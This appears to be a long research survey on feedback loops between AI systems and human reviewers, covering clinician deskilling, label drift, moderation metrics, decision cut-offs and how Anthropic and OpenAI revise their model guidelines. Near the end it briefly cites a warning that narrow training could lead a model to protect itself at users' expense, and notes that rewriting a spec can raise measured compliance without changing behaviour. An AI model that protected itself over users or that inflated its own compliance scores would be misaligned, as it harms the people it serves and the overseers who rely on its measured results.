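A heavier workload may also have lowered detection in the second period. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, below their earlier unaided rate. The number of examinations had almost doubled, because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from waiting lists. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report withdrawal time, the time doctors spend inspecting the bowel as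 they draw the instrument out. Without it, readers cannot check whether the doctors were hurrying.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) makes a further, weaker objection, that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which it finds "difficult to square with genuine skill loss". But adenomas per examination fell by 20 per cent, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result. The fall was not significant because counts vary more from patient to patient. Advanced adenomas were so rare that the data cannot exclude a fall of almost half.

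A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with detection software, and found no lasting loss of skill. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the period and 27.2 per cent after it. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.76 to 1.12, excludes a decline as large as the one in the Polish study (0.69), although the two studies counted different growths. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had the software, but the gain that remained afterwards was not significant once adjusted for differences between patients.

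The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software by the time Pedersen and colleagues tested them, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. That would be little help to a hospital that keeps its software and has an occasional failure, since its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

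### Skills that people never acquire, or stop practising

The risk may be greater for people who are still learning. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants with an AI assistant did better than a control group on the first 12 fraction problems. After the assistant was removed, they solved fewer problems than the control group and gave up more often. Some of the gap could be because weaker participants passed the entry check with the assistant's help. A second experiment was designed to rule this out. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar drop with logic puzzles, but how much people kept reasoning for themselves mattered more than how often they asked for help.

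Training with a model does not always weaken later performance. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with detection software performed better later. Detection software highlights a spot that the trainee must still judge, whereas an assistant that solves a fraction problem leaves the student nothing to practise. This difference could explain the conflicting results, though no study here tests it directly.

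Even a well-run organisation may let its reviewers' skills decline. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that uses an automated checker alongside human reviewers and pays to keep the reviewers in practice. The better the checker, the fewer extra errors a skilled reviewer catches while the checker is working, so the organisation gains less from paying for practice. In their numerical illustration, an organisation with the best checker detects 99.3 per cent of errors, compared with 86.8 per cent for one with the weakest. When the checker first fails, detection drops to 21.5 per cent with the best checker and 75.0 per cent with the weakest. The organisation foresees this loss and accepts it because doing so is cheaper than paying for more practice.

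The percentages depend on assumed costs and rates of forgetting, but the mechanism is plausible wherever failures are rare. Some regulators prevent it by requiring a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan report that American airline pilots may not serve on an aircraft type unless they have made three take-offs and landings in it within the previous 90 days.

### When reviewed answers become training data

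A feedback loop forms when an organisation trains its next model on decisions that people made with the previous model's help. In pre-annotation, a model proposes a label and a person accepts or corrects it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested pre-annotation with 2,784 people, who checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of company emissions.

Half the participants, chosen at random, had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a figure. They made fewer corrections and missed more errors than the other half, but they also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68 per cent, against 66). Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. People with favourable views of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

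Which errors survive review matters most for the next model. Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures but only 31 per cent of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Suppose a model makes each kind of error in 10 per cent of cases, and its successor reproduces whatever errors remain in the labels. The gain is then the share of errors that reviewers miss. Misspellings fall to 1.8 per cent after one round and 0.3 after two, while errors about the rules fall only to 6.9 and then 4.8. If training also enlarges the surviving errors by half, the gain for errors about the rules rises above 1 and those errors grow. The network in the faces experiment enlarged its bias fivefold. The 31 per cent is based on very few tables, so the example shows the mechanism rather than a typical rate.

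Experts may be better at correcting labels but still fail to add missing ones. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) studied 18 clinicians who annotated records with some labels already filled in. They mostly recognised the wrong labels, but they took less initiative in adding labels the system had not suggested. Those additions are the most useful for training a new model, because they cover what the old one missed.

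Each override marks a case where a person disagreed with the model, but cases without an override are harder to interpret. If a loan officer approves every recommendation without reading it, the lender's records will show human agreement throughout, even though the labels are the model's own output. Retraining on those labels has a gain of 1, as when a language model learns only from its own text.

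Beck and colleagues warn that agreement among reviewers can overstate the quality of labels when all the reviewers saw the same suggestion. The same problem weakens the proposal by De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova to fill in missing outcomes with experts' judgements where those are consistent, because experts who have used one model for years may be consistent because they share its bias.

### What a fall in overrides can mean

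Sánchez proposes override rates as a possible safety indicator, subject to testing. The rate is ambiguous on its own because it counts both the wrong recommendations that reviewers catch and the right ones they reject by mistake. The invented figures below show two ways the rate could fall from 9.8 to 5.1 per cent.

| | Wrong recommendations | Share of these caught | Right recommendations overridden | Override rate | Model errors that get through |
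|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10% | 80% | 2% | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Later, with a better model | 4% | 80% | 2% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Later, with a less attentive reviewer | 10% | 40% | 1.2% | 5.1% | 6.0% |

The two reviewers have the same override rate, but the less attentive one lets through more than seven times as many errors. Overrides can also fall because cases have become easier or because a manager has added a form to fill in. Legal duties of human oversight assume that the reviewer would notice a wrong recommendation, which an override count cannot establish.

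Later outcomes help show whether people judged correctly, but there are none for refused loan applicants. Records of how long people spent on each decision are a poor substitute. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 55 seconds on both the items they got right and the items they got wrong.

A better way to test reviewers is to plant wrong recommendations in cases whose answers the organisation already knows. The share of these errors that a reviewer catches does not depend on how often the real model errs. About 25 planted cases are usually enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 80 per cent from one who catches 40, but distinguishing 80 from 70 takes about 300. Someone also has to stop the planted errors from affecting real people.

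Giving reviewers comparable cases without a recommendation helps to identify why they miss problems when the model's advice is wrong. If they spot the problem alone but miss it when they see the wrong advice, they are deferring. If they also miss it alone, mistakes that lean the same way as the model's suggest carry-over, while mistakes in both directions suggest a loss of skill. This comparison needs a baseline from before deployment, or reviewers who have never used the model. Gan and Gan likewise recommend detection tests to tell deference from lost competence, and note that the same tests can reveal a checker that has stopped working unnoticed.

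### Herding among language models

An organisation might replace some reviewers with language models to get more opinions on each case. Those opinions are not independent if each model sees what the others chose. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, using 13 language models and 168,480 agents. Each agent was a copy of one model with an assigned age, taste in music and other traits.

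Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one population of agents worked without information about each other. In eight other populations, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had so far, and in eight more, the songs were also listed from most to least popular. Each population used a single model and kept its own counts, so differences between populations with the same model and setup show how much depended on early choices.

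The counts changed the results for every model. The choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who had chosen independently did, in 12 of the 13 models with the counts alone and in all 13 with the ranked list. Models that reason step by step before answering herded less than the others, and so did models with higher scores on a general index of ability. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to herd less on tasks this simple, but they found a less susceptible model did not reliably correct its early mistakes.

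They compared these results with Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. People also followed others' choices, but in 15 of 16 populations their later choices moved closer to the songs' independent appeal. With the ranked list, the correlation between popularity and appeal rose from 0.58 in the first half to 0.66 in the second for people, while the average change for the language models was close to zero. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, the models' choices were also about four times as far from independent judgement as people's were with the ranked list, and nine times as far with the counts alone.

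Those ratios do not fairly measure the difference between people and language models, because Music Lab's participants listened to real recordings and decided for themselves how many to try, while the agents read lyrics and had to choose exactly four. Hashemi and colleagues say that only a matched experiment with people could settle the comparison. Their agents did not learn between choices. Earlier choices affected later ones through the displayed counts, so the results do not show what retraining on those choices would do.

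A visible count can make early choices self-reinforcing among people too. This qualifies the reassuring result from the faces experiment, where human answers did not spread a bias, because participants saw one person's answer to each array and never a count of how many people had given it. Showing loan officers how many colleagues have already approved an applicant is closer to what Music Lab did, and a lender would do better to collect the officers' opinions before showing them the count.

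## How model outputs change the categories people use

People and a model sometimes disagree about a case because the category's definition is unclear, even though neither has made a mistake. For example, a social media company that removes harassment has to decide whether "harassment" includes a sarcastic reply that hundreds of users repeat to the same person. Its decision changes what later labels mean, and therefore what the next model trained on them learns.

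### One revision of a definition

The loop begins when a company writes a definition, which reviewers use to label a sample of posts. The company trains a model on those labels and uses it to sort new posts. Appeals and complaints tend to concern posts near the boundary of the definition, and after enough of them the company revises it. The company can then relabel its old posts or keep the existing labels. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), a paper on how platforms moderate content, notes that relabelling old data is often impractical.

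Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts meet the old definition of harassment. The new definition covers those 50 and another 30 that are pile-on replies, so the measured rate rises from 5 to 8 per cent although nobody has behaved differently. If the company trains a model on both sets of labels, the same 30 posts appear once as acceptable and once as harassment. Nothing in the posts explains why their labels differ, so the best-fitting forecast is a 50 per cent chance that each is labelled harassment.

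Most companies will have many more old labels than new ones. Say the archive holds 10,000 posts with old labels, and reviewers label a random 1,000 each month under the new definition. After one month, only one in eleven labels on pile-on replies is "harassment", so a retrained model gives these replies a 9 per cent probability of being harassment. If the company removes posts above 50 per cent, the new definition has no effect on removals for ten months. In the eleventh month the probability passes 50 per cent, and the share of posts the model flags jumps from 5 to 8 per cent. If reviewers label only the posts that the model flags, this jump never happens, because the pile-on replies stay below the cut-off and get no new labels.

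A test set labeled under the old definition misleads the company too. A model that applies the new definition perfectly will appear to flag 30 cases wrongly for every 50 it flags correctly, while a model that still applies the old definition will get a perfect score.

### Measured harm on social platforms

Meta publishes a figure called prevalence, an estimate of how often rule-breaking content appears on Facebook and Instagram. In one quarter, prevalence rose on both platforms for nudity and violent content, and on Facebook for bullying and harassment. Social Media Today quotes Meta's explanation that the rise was largely due to better reviewer training and workflows, "which impacts how samples are labeled when measuring prevalence". So a measured rate can change when reviewers learn to apply the same definition differently.

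Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that after Meta relaxed its rules in 2025, it acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, the lowest figure since 2018. The digital-rights group SMEX argues that fewer violations may reflect looser rules rather than less harm. Engadget adds that Meta had also stopped searching proactively for all but the most serious violations. Either change could lower the total even if users behaved the same way, and the total alone cannot show how much each contributed.

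According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company is deploying more advanced AI to enforce its rules and using AI to help measure how common violating content is. If both systems learn from the same labels, the measurement could leave out the same violations that enforcement misses. People would have to label a random sample independently to find them.

### Whether models follow a new definition

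Language models seem to let a company avoid relying on the archive, because it can put the new definition in the prompt instead of retraining. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to such a change, using two editions of the labelling rules from the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States. The 2024 edition no longer counts labour strikes, so a picket by striking nurses is a protest only under the 2021 rules. Three models labelled the same 3,249 texts under each edition.

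| Model | Protests, 2021 rules | Protests, 2024 rules | Texts changed from yes to no | Texts changed from no to yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.6% | 61.3% | 264 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 66.1% | 57.6% | 284 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.0% | 70.3% | 309 | 14 |

The revision changed 10 to 20 per cent of the labels, depending on the model. Rewording a protest definition without changing its rules changed 6 to 12 per cent. The number of changes is therefore only modest evidence that the models applied the new rule, but the direction of the changes is strong evidence that they did.

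Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell by less than two points, although a net 295 texts, or 9 per cent, went from yes to no. On balance, about 240 texts that it had called indeterminate must have become protests. A nearly steady rate can thus hide a large turnover in what the category contains. (Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included many borderline texts, so the same revision would probably change fewer labels in an ordinary news sample.)

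Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*. They attached each definition to another category's name, so that the description of a march might appear under "rally". On protest reports, the small model Mistral-7B used the names' original meanings in 56 per cent of cases and the new definitions in 11 per cent. Further training on the old human labels made two small models use the original meanings more often on all three datasets, by 5 to 29 percentage points. The training also clearly increased use of the new definitions in only one of those six comparisons, by two points.

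This test is harsher than an ordinary revision because it requires a model to use words against their normal meaning, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. These differences probably explain much of the contrast with Mamaev and colleagues' findings. But *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that reversing the criterion for judging medical answers reversed the verdict in only 17 per cent of cases with one set of answers and 32 per cent with another.

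Mishra and colleagues had Mistral-7B classify reports of political violence under new definitions, with past examples in the prompt. It scored 0.37 out of 1 when the examples had their old labels, and 0.74 after they relabelled the examples to match the new definitions. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes handling policy changes by updating a library of decided cases instead of changing the model. On this evidence, that would work only if someone re-decides the affected old cases.

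### Versions of labels

A company can keep its old labels usable by recording when each one was applied, who or what applied it, and which version of the definition it follows. A model can then learn from labels that contradict each other. *CoPE* (2025) describes a small language model deliberately trained on the same content with different labels under different policies. The model was given the policy with the content, and because the same content could have different labels, it had to use the policy's text to get them right. In the harassment example, "acceptable under version 1" and "harassment under version 2" are both correct, and a model trained on both can learn what the revision changed.

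Keeping versions of the definition also makes the measured rates comparable. If reviewers label the same 1,000 posts under both definitions, they can estimate the three-point rise to within about 1.1 points, with 95 per cent confidence. Using a separate sample of 1,000 posts for each definition would double that margin of error.

Broadening a category takes more relabelling work than narrowing it. Reviewers have to search 950 posts labelled acceptable to find the 30 that count as harassment under the broader definition, but they need to reread only the 80 posts in the category to return to the narrower one. A company with few reviewers therefore has a small incentive to narrow its categories and leave them narrow.

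Software can reduce this work. CoPE's developers used AI to label content under two versions of a policy, and people then reviewed only the posts whose labels differed. The developers used these differences to find unclear wording. However, this method misses any post that gets the same wrong label under both versions.

### Criteria that change during grading

A model's outputs can also change what people want from it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. The researchers watched nine practitioners use it. In the standard task, the model picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants marked some outputs good or bad, and EvalGen chose the checks that best matched their marks.

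Grading the outputs changed the criteria the participants were using, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's behaviour. Two of them had at first rejected any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of these two also gave some outputs bad marks just to stay consistent with earlier marks, so consistent labels may not reflect the grader's current judgement.

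The sessions lasted about an hour, and the participants were experienced developers who mostly worked on the same task. The study is good evidence that criteria drift happens but does not measure how common it is. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting them to the particular outputs they saw. This is plausible, but the sessions were too short to test it.

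Human labellers used to prompt some revisions to category definitions. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, point out that expert annotators ask whether strikes count as protests, or how many people make a protest, which forces researchers to settle the definition. A language model can return a plausible label without raising such questions, so the researcher may never learn that the definition had a gap.

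*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) tested whether standards stay the same over a longer period. In the study, 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas in each round came from an AI system, and one idea by human authors appeared in both. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.12 to 1.01. Individual ratings were only moderately consistent between rounds, with a reliability of 0.59 (1 is perfect agreement). The weight that researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities did not change detectably. These results are better evidence of inconsistent ratings than of the drift in judgment that the title describes.

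Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned the AI system to the first ratings and let it choose the ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher. When each researcher's change in rating for the repeated idea was subtracted, the difference became −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so the tuning may have had no effect or may have produced the full 0.29-point increase. Without the repeated idea, Zhang and colleagues would have had no reason to doubt the improvement.

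Practice does not necessarily make people better judges. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating chatbot answers became familiar with the criteria but did not clearly become more accurate. They paid more attention to references in the second round, yet tended to reward the number of sources instead of their quality.

These studies don't show how much of the change comes from the model, because neither Shankar and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues had a comparison group that set or applied criteria without seeing AI outputs. Designers have nonetheless accepted the idea that seeing outputs changes people's criteria. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a scoring tool that derives criteria from examples on the premise that people discover what they want by looking at outputs.

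### People who change because of their category

People, unlike tweets, can react to how they are labeled. The philosopher Ian Hacking called the result the looping effect. In *Kinds of People* (2006), he described people as "moving targets" because studying and classifying them changes them, so they are no longer quite the same kind of people. Hacking's cases included multiple personality in the 1980s and dissociative fugue, a kind of wandering with memory loss, in the 1890s. Tsou (2025) illustrates the effect with depression. People with the diagnosis may behave as others expect depressed people to behave, for example by expressing their depression as guilt, and psychiatrists may then have to revise the classification.

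One objection is that looping also happens to things other than people. Doctors classify some bacteria as dangerous and treat them with antibiotics, and the bacteria become resistant. A defender of Hacking can reply that people, unlike bacteria, know how they are classified and respond to what it means. Critics also doubt that looping makes every human category unstable. For example, the way people express depression could change while the underlying illness stays the same.

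In *Capricious Kinds*, Laimann (2020) argues that this dispute about instability overlooks feedback that stabilises a category. For example, a lender's forecast that a town is risky can fulfil itself, because the higher interest rates that follow help to keep the town risky. Stabilising feedback may be the more serious problem for an automated system, because nobody has a reason to investigate a category that stays steady.

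An automated classifier can produce looping even when people, like the bacteria, don't know how they were classified. A refused loan or a removed post still changes what they can do next. In Hacking's account, experts revise the classification when the people it describes change. Retraining a model can shift the category's boundary automatically, and possibly unnoticed, while the written definition stays the same.

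### Who counts as poor in Peru

Peru uses SISFOH, a national system that classifies households by poverty, to decide who may receive several social benefits. According to IJNet's *Uncovering algorithmic harm in Peru's pension program*, SISFOH uses a proxy means test, a formula that estimates poverty from indirect signs such as housing, utilities and household assets. Because the formula assesses whole households, an older person who lives with relatives can be classified as not extremely poor even if those relatives provide no care or money. The reporters found that many people had lost support even though their lives had not really improved.

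In *AI public value creation*, Cordella and Gualdi (2026) use SISFOH to argue that such systems change what a government means by helping the poor. Officials can defend a decision as an objective calculation, so they have less need to defend it politically. Poverty comes to mean what the standard classes measure, and staff carry out the result where they might once have used discretion. Cordella and Gualdi call the outcome "algorithmic public value lock-in", in which a debatable definition becomes part of the technical infrastructure and is then hard to revise democratically. LSE's summary of the research, *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, concludes that governments should keep AI systems open to scrutiny, revision and democratic challenge.

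The argument rests on an in-depth study of one system, which can show how lock-in might work, but not how common it is or how much of it the algorithm causes. Paper forms and fixed poverty lines also leave people out, and governments were slow to change them long before automation. Cordella and Gualdi cautiously write that the effects "potentially insulate" these choices from political negotiation. GIJN's account of the reporters' investigation treats SISFOH as an automated system that need not be advanced AI. Cordella and Gualdi's findings may therefore apply more to standardised scoring than to machine learning.

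Meta's categories changed so easily that its figures became hard to compare. SISFOH shows the opposite danger, because Peru's poverty category changed too little to include people it had missed. Part of the problem is that the formula has to classify a household even when it has no information about neglect. The language models in Mamaev and colleagues' study, by contrast, could reply "indeterminate" when a text lacked a fact that the definition required, and Gemma did so for 63 per cent of texts under one protest definition.

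### Learning or fitting

A revised category may serve people's purpose better (learning) or merely match what the model detects easily (fitting). Both kinds of revision can improve the model's score. Suppose people agree that 80 of the 1,000 posts are harassment, of which 50 contain threats or slurs and 30 are pile-on replies. The model finds 48 of the 50 but only 6 of the 30, so it catches 68 per cent of harassment. If the company drops pile-ons from the definition, the same model catches 96 per cent, and measured harassment falls from 8 to 5 per cent even though the people facing pile-ons are no better off.

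The narrower definition could still be right. Reviewers may be unable to tell a pile-on from a crowd of people with a fair complaint, and the company may not want to silence the complaint. That reason would hold even if the model made no mistakes. The same test is useful for the two participants who relaxed "all proper nouns" to "most". They may have realised that other entities were useful to them, or they may have lowered their standard because the model kept failing to meet it. Asking what they would want from a perfect model would help to distinguish these explanations.

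Software can now fit category definitions to a classifier automatically. In *Iterative Definition Refinement for Zero-Shot Classification via LLM-Based Semantic Prototype Optimization* (2026), a language model rewrites the definitions of web-page categories based on a classifier's score and, in one version, the categories the classifier most often confuses. This is harmless while the correct labels stay fixed, because only the wording changes. If reviewers later use the rewritten definitions to label new pages, the categories themselves may shift towards distinctions the classifier can make.

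Greater agreement among models is not evidence of learning. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) used five language models to score text against written criteria, then had one of them rewrite the clauses on which the models disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the five rose from about 0.58 to 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with human experts did not change detectably. On medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. CoPE's developers required agreement of at least 0.9 among raters for each policy. This carries a similar risk, because dropping the hard cases is an easy way to reach that level.

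*LLJ Cards* (2026) recommends that people who use language models as judges write down the concept they want to measure, how their criteria represent it and where those criteria fall short. It also recommends designing an evaluation around its goal rather than the tool's abilities. If a company wrote this record before deployment, it could later compare proposed revisions with it. The record would not settle whose purpose counts, and *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation also needs deliberation, appeals and attention to a community's values. People who have not seen the model's decisions could apply both the original and the proposed definition to a random sample, and the affected users could then discuss the posts whose status changes. The harassment example has only 30 such posts, few enough to read one by one.

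## How model outputs and exceptions change the rules

A lender can change whom it lends to by changing its decision rule, even if its definition of default stays the same. The rule may be a number, like the 20 per cent cut-off, or a written policy that a language model applies. Organisations revise both kinds of rule when they dislike the results, but the results they see depend partly on the rule they already have.

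### Moving a cut-off

Workload is an ordinary reason to move a cut-off. A benefits office with staff to investigate 200 claims a week might set its cut-off so that 200 claims score above it. If 10,000 claims arrive each week, it investigates the 2 per cent with the highest scores. If a recession doubles the number of claims, it investigates only the top 1 per cent, and some scores that would have led to an investigation before the recession no longer do. The office's new findings then cover a narrower range of scores, so its next model has less evidence about claims just below the new cut-off.

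Error counts tend to push a cut-off in one direction, because selective labels hide one kind of error. Suppose the lender tightens its cut-off from 20 to 15 per cent after a bad year. Of every 1,000 applicants between the two cut-offs, about 175 would have defaulted and 825 would have repaid. The default rate falls, which looks like success, but the lender's records don't show the 825 good customers it lost. Another bad year will produce another argument for tightening, while any argument for loosening has to come from outside, such as from a rival's profits. At the benefits office, the hidden error is missed fraud, so the counts push towards opening fewer files.

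Overrides are harder to interpret. Suppose loan officers approve a third of the applicants who miss the 20 per cent cut-off by up to two points, and the credit committee responds by moving it to 22. If the officers approved those applicants because of real strengths in their files, they should approve a smaller share of the riskier applicants who now just miss. But if they tend to help anyone who narrowly misses, they will also approve a third of the applicants between 22 and 24, and the committee will move the cut-off again at its next review. The committee could find out which explanation is right by having officers judge some files without seeing the score or the cut-off.

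### Why a rule can settle in more than one place

Applicants respond to cut-offs too. Some improve only the recorded feature, while others become better qualified if the reward seems worth the effort. In 1993 the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury modelled the second response to study the long-run effects of affirmative action.

In an invented example, 100 students each decide whether to study. The effort required is spread evenly across them, from none to as much as a university place is worth. Students who study get a high score one time in five and a middle score otherwise. Those who don't get a middle score one time in five and a low score otherwise. The university cannot see who studied, and it admits middle scorers only if at least two thirds of them did.

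| | University admits middle and high scores | University admits high scores only |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a place for a student who studies | 100% | 20% |
| Chance for a student who does not | 20% | 0% |
| Students who find studying worthwhile | 80 | 20 |
| Share of middle scorers who studied | 94% | 50% |

Both rules are in equilibrium, meaning the university has no reason to change its rule after students respond to it. The students have the same abilities and costs in both columns. If the university starts with the strict rule, its data will support keeping that rule, and it will not learn that the other rule would also have worked, however often it retrains.

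*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2020) extends the model to many features and to groups whose features differ. A Microsoft Research summary of the paper gives an admissions example. Qualified students score above 1200 in one group and above 1500 in another, perhaps because the test suits the groups differently. A cut-off of 1400 turns away some qualified students from the first group, so fewer students in that group invest in qualifications. The next year's data contain fewer qualified students scoring between 1200 and 1500, so the university raises the cut-off to 1500, which discourages the first group further.

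When no single rule suits every group, the paper finds that there tend to be several equilibria, each favouring a different group in the sense that a larger share of that group becomes qualified. By the same reasoning, a cut-off of 1200 could harm the second group, because its students would have less reason to invest if they could be admitted without doing so.

Separate rules for each group may help or hurt. In the invented example, suppose there are two groups of 100, and the share who study has settled at 80 per cent in the first and 20 per cent in the second. Under separate rules, both groups stay at those levels. Under a single rule, the university finds that 80 per cent of all middle scorers studied, so it admits them, and the second group also rises to 80 per cent. But if the second group is four times as large as the first, only 65 per cent of all middle scorers studied, so the university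 rejects them and the first group falls to 20 per cent.

Subsidising the cost of becoming qualified is more reliable. The paper finds that this raises the disadvantaged group's qualification rate at equilibrium, whether or not the available features allow a rule that makes no errors. In the example, a subsidy worth 14 per cent of the value of a place would raise the number who study from 20 to 34, just enough for the university to start admitting middle scorers. After that, 80 would study even without the subsidy. Earlier research found that subsidising test preparation can harm a disadvantaged group, because preparation changes scores without changing qualifications.

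These results come from theory and from experiments on partly simulated data. They assume that people know their group's chances and weigh them against the cost, which many seventeen-year-olds surely don't do. The results are still a reason to doubt any cut-off based only on data gathered under that same cut-off.

### One late claim

Another problem is that a written rule may not fit a case its authors never considered. Suppose a railway company requires passengers to claim refunds within 28 days, and a passenger who spent six weeks in hospital claims on day 45. The language model that handles claims refuses, as the rule requires, and a human reviewer objects.

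The company could rewrite the rule to say "within 28 days, or as soon as reasonably possible". Passengers who claim late would then explain why, including some who would not have applied under the old wording, so the company would learn how often people have a good reason. However, its decisions would depend on how the model interprets "reasonably", and a new version of the model could interpret it differently. As with a revised definition, refusal rates before and after the change would not be comparable.

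A specific exception for hospital stays is more predictable, and the company can count how often passengers use it. But the new data will mostly be about hospital stays. A passenger who missed the deadline while caring for a dying parent will look like any other late claimant unless someone reads the claim. The company may add another exception after each new objection, and passengers who know the list will have a reason to describe their cases to fit it.

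Retraining the model on the reviewer's decision would not change the text of the rule. The next hospital patient might get a refund, but passengers who read the rule would still see a 28-day limit, and many with good reasons for missing it would never apply. An auditor who compared decisions with the text would record the refund as an error. If the company then trained the model on the auditor's findings, it would go back to refusing these refunds.

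Training a model on one kind of case can also affect how it handles others. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which guides the training of Anthropic's Claude models, gives the example of teaching a model always to recommend professional help when people discuss emotional topics, even when this isn't in their interest. It warns that the model may generalise from this to protecting itself at the expense of the people it serves. A refund model trained to excuse one missed deadline could likewise become lenient about others.

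Adding an exception probably works best when the circumstance is rare and easy to describe. If there are many different good reasons for exceptions, it is probably better to rewrite the rule. Retraining alone seems the worst of the three choices because passengers cannot see that the rule has changed.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI revise their documents

AI developers face these choices on a much larger scale. An AI constitution is a document of values and rules that developers train a language model to follow. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, while OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec.

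*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) traces how Anthropic's constitution changed. The 2022 research version had fewer than 350 words. The 2023 version consisted of short instructions for choosing between responses, drawn from sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and DeepMind's rules for its chatbot Sparrow. The January 2026 version is a long document that explains the reasons behind its values and keeps a small set of absolute prohibitions.

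Model behaviour helped prompt that rewrite. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), Claude had struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. An Anthropic spokesperson told *Fortune* reporter Nolan (2026) that models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways". This approach resembles the railway's first option and has the same drawback. Askell and colleagues accept that judgement adapts better than rules to new cases but is less predictable and harder to evaluate.

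OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributed a major update to external feedback and the company's own research. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes the revision of October 2026, which organises the text around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, and drops most rules about style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and concluded that the gap between OpenAI's approach and Anthropic's had, if anything, widened, because OpenAI still writes principles of action while Anthropic emphasises character. Both companies have moved away from detailed instructions, but OpenAI kept its ranking of whose instructions prevail.

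According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company may propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. Most updates respond to public feedback, problems that staff find during development, changes in safety policy, or new capabilities and products. At Anthropic, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith led the writing of Claude's constitution, with comments from colleagues and external reviewers. They call it the final authority on the company's vision for Claude and expect to keep revising it.

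A better model can make a rule unnecessary. OpenAI once advised its models to show their working before answering difficult calculations, but later models learned to do so through reinforcement learning. When training accidentally teaches behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI changes either the behaviour or the document. Either choice can be right, but changing the document raises measured compliance without changing behaviour, just as a narrower definition of harassment makes a moderation model look better. It again helps to ask whether the company would want the new wording even if the model had followed the old wording perfectly.

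OpenAI reports a milder effect of this kind in its own results. It tests older models against newer policies, and this accounts for a small part of the improvement it measures over time. Publishing each version of the policies helps outsiders check, and OpenAI values written rules partly because "they constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit".

The companies differ most clearly in how they treat comments from the models themselves. Askell and colleagues write mainly for Claude, list several Claude models as authors, and ask current models for feedback on the text. They want to know if Claude disagrees with it after reflection, and they hope to develop more formal ways to find out. OpenAI writes mainly for people, and the four things that usually lead it to update its text do not include comments from models. In its October revision, OpenAI does tell GPT to flag disagreements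 with decisions, according to Mowshowitz, but this alone does not give the model a part in revising the text.

A model's approval is weak evidence that a constitution is good, because developers trained the model on an earlier version. If the model learned a mistake from that version, it may approve of the same mistake in the next one. An objection that persisted despite training in the other direction is more informative. A report that two passages conflict is also more informative than approval, but neither kind of feedback determines what the text should require.

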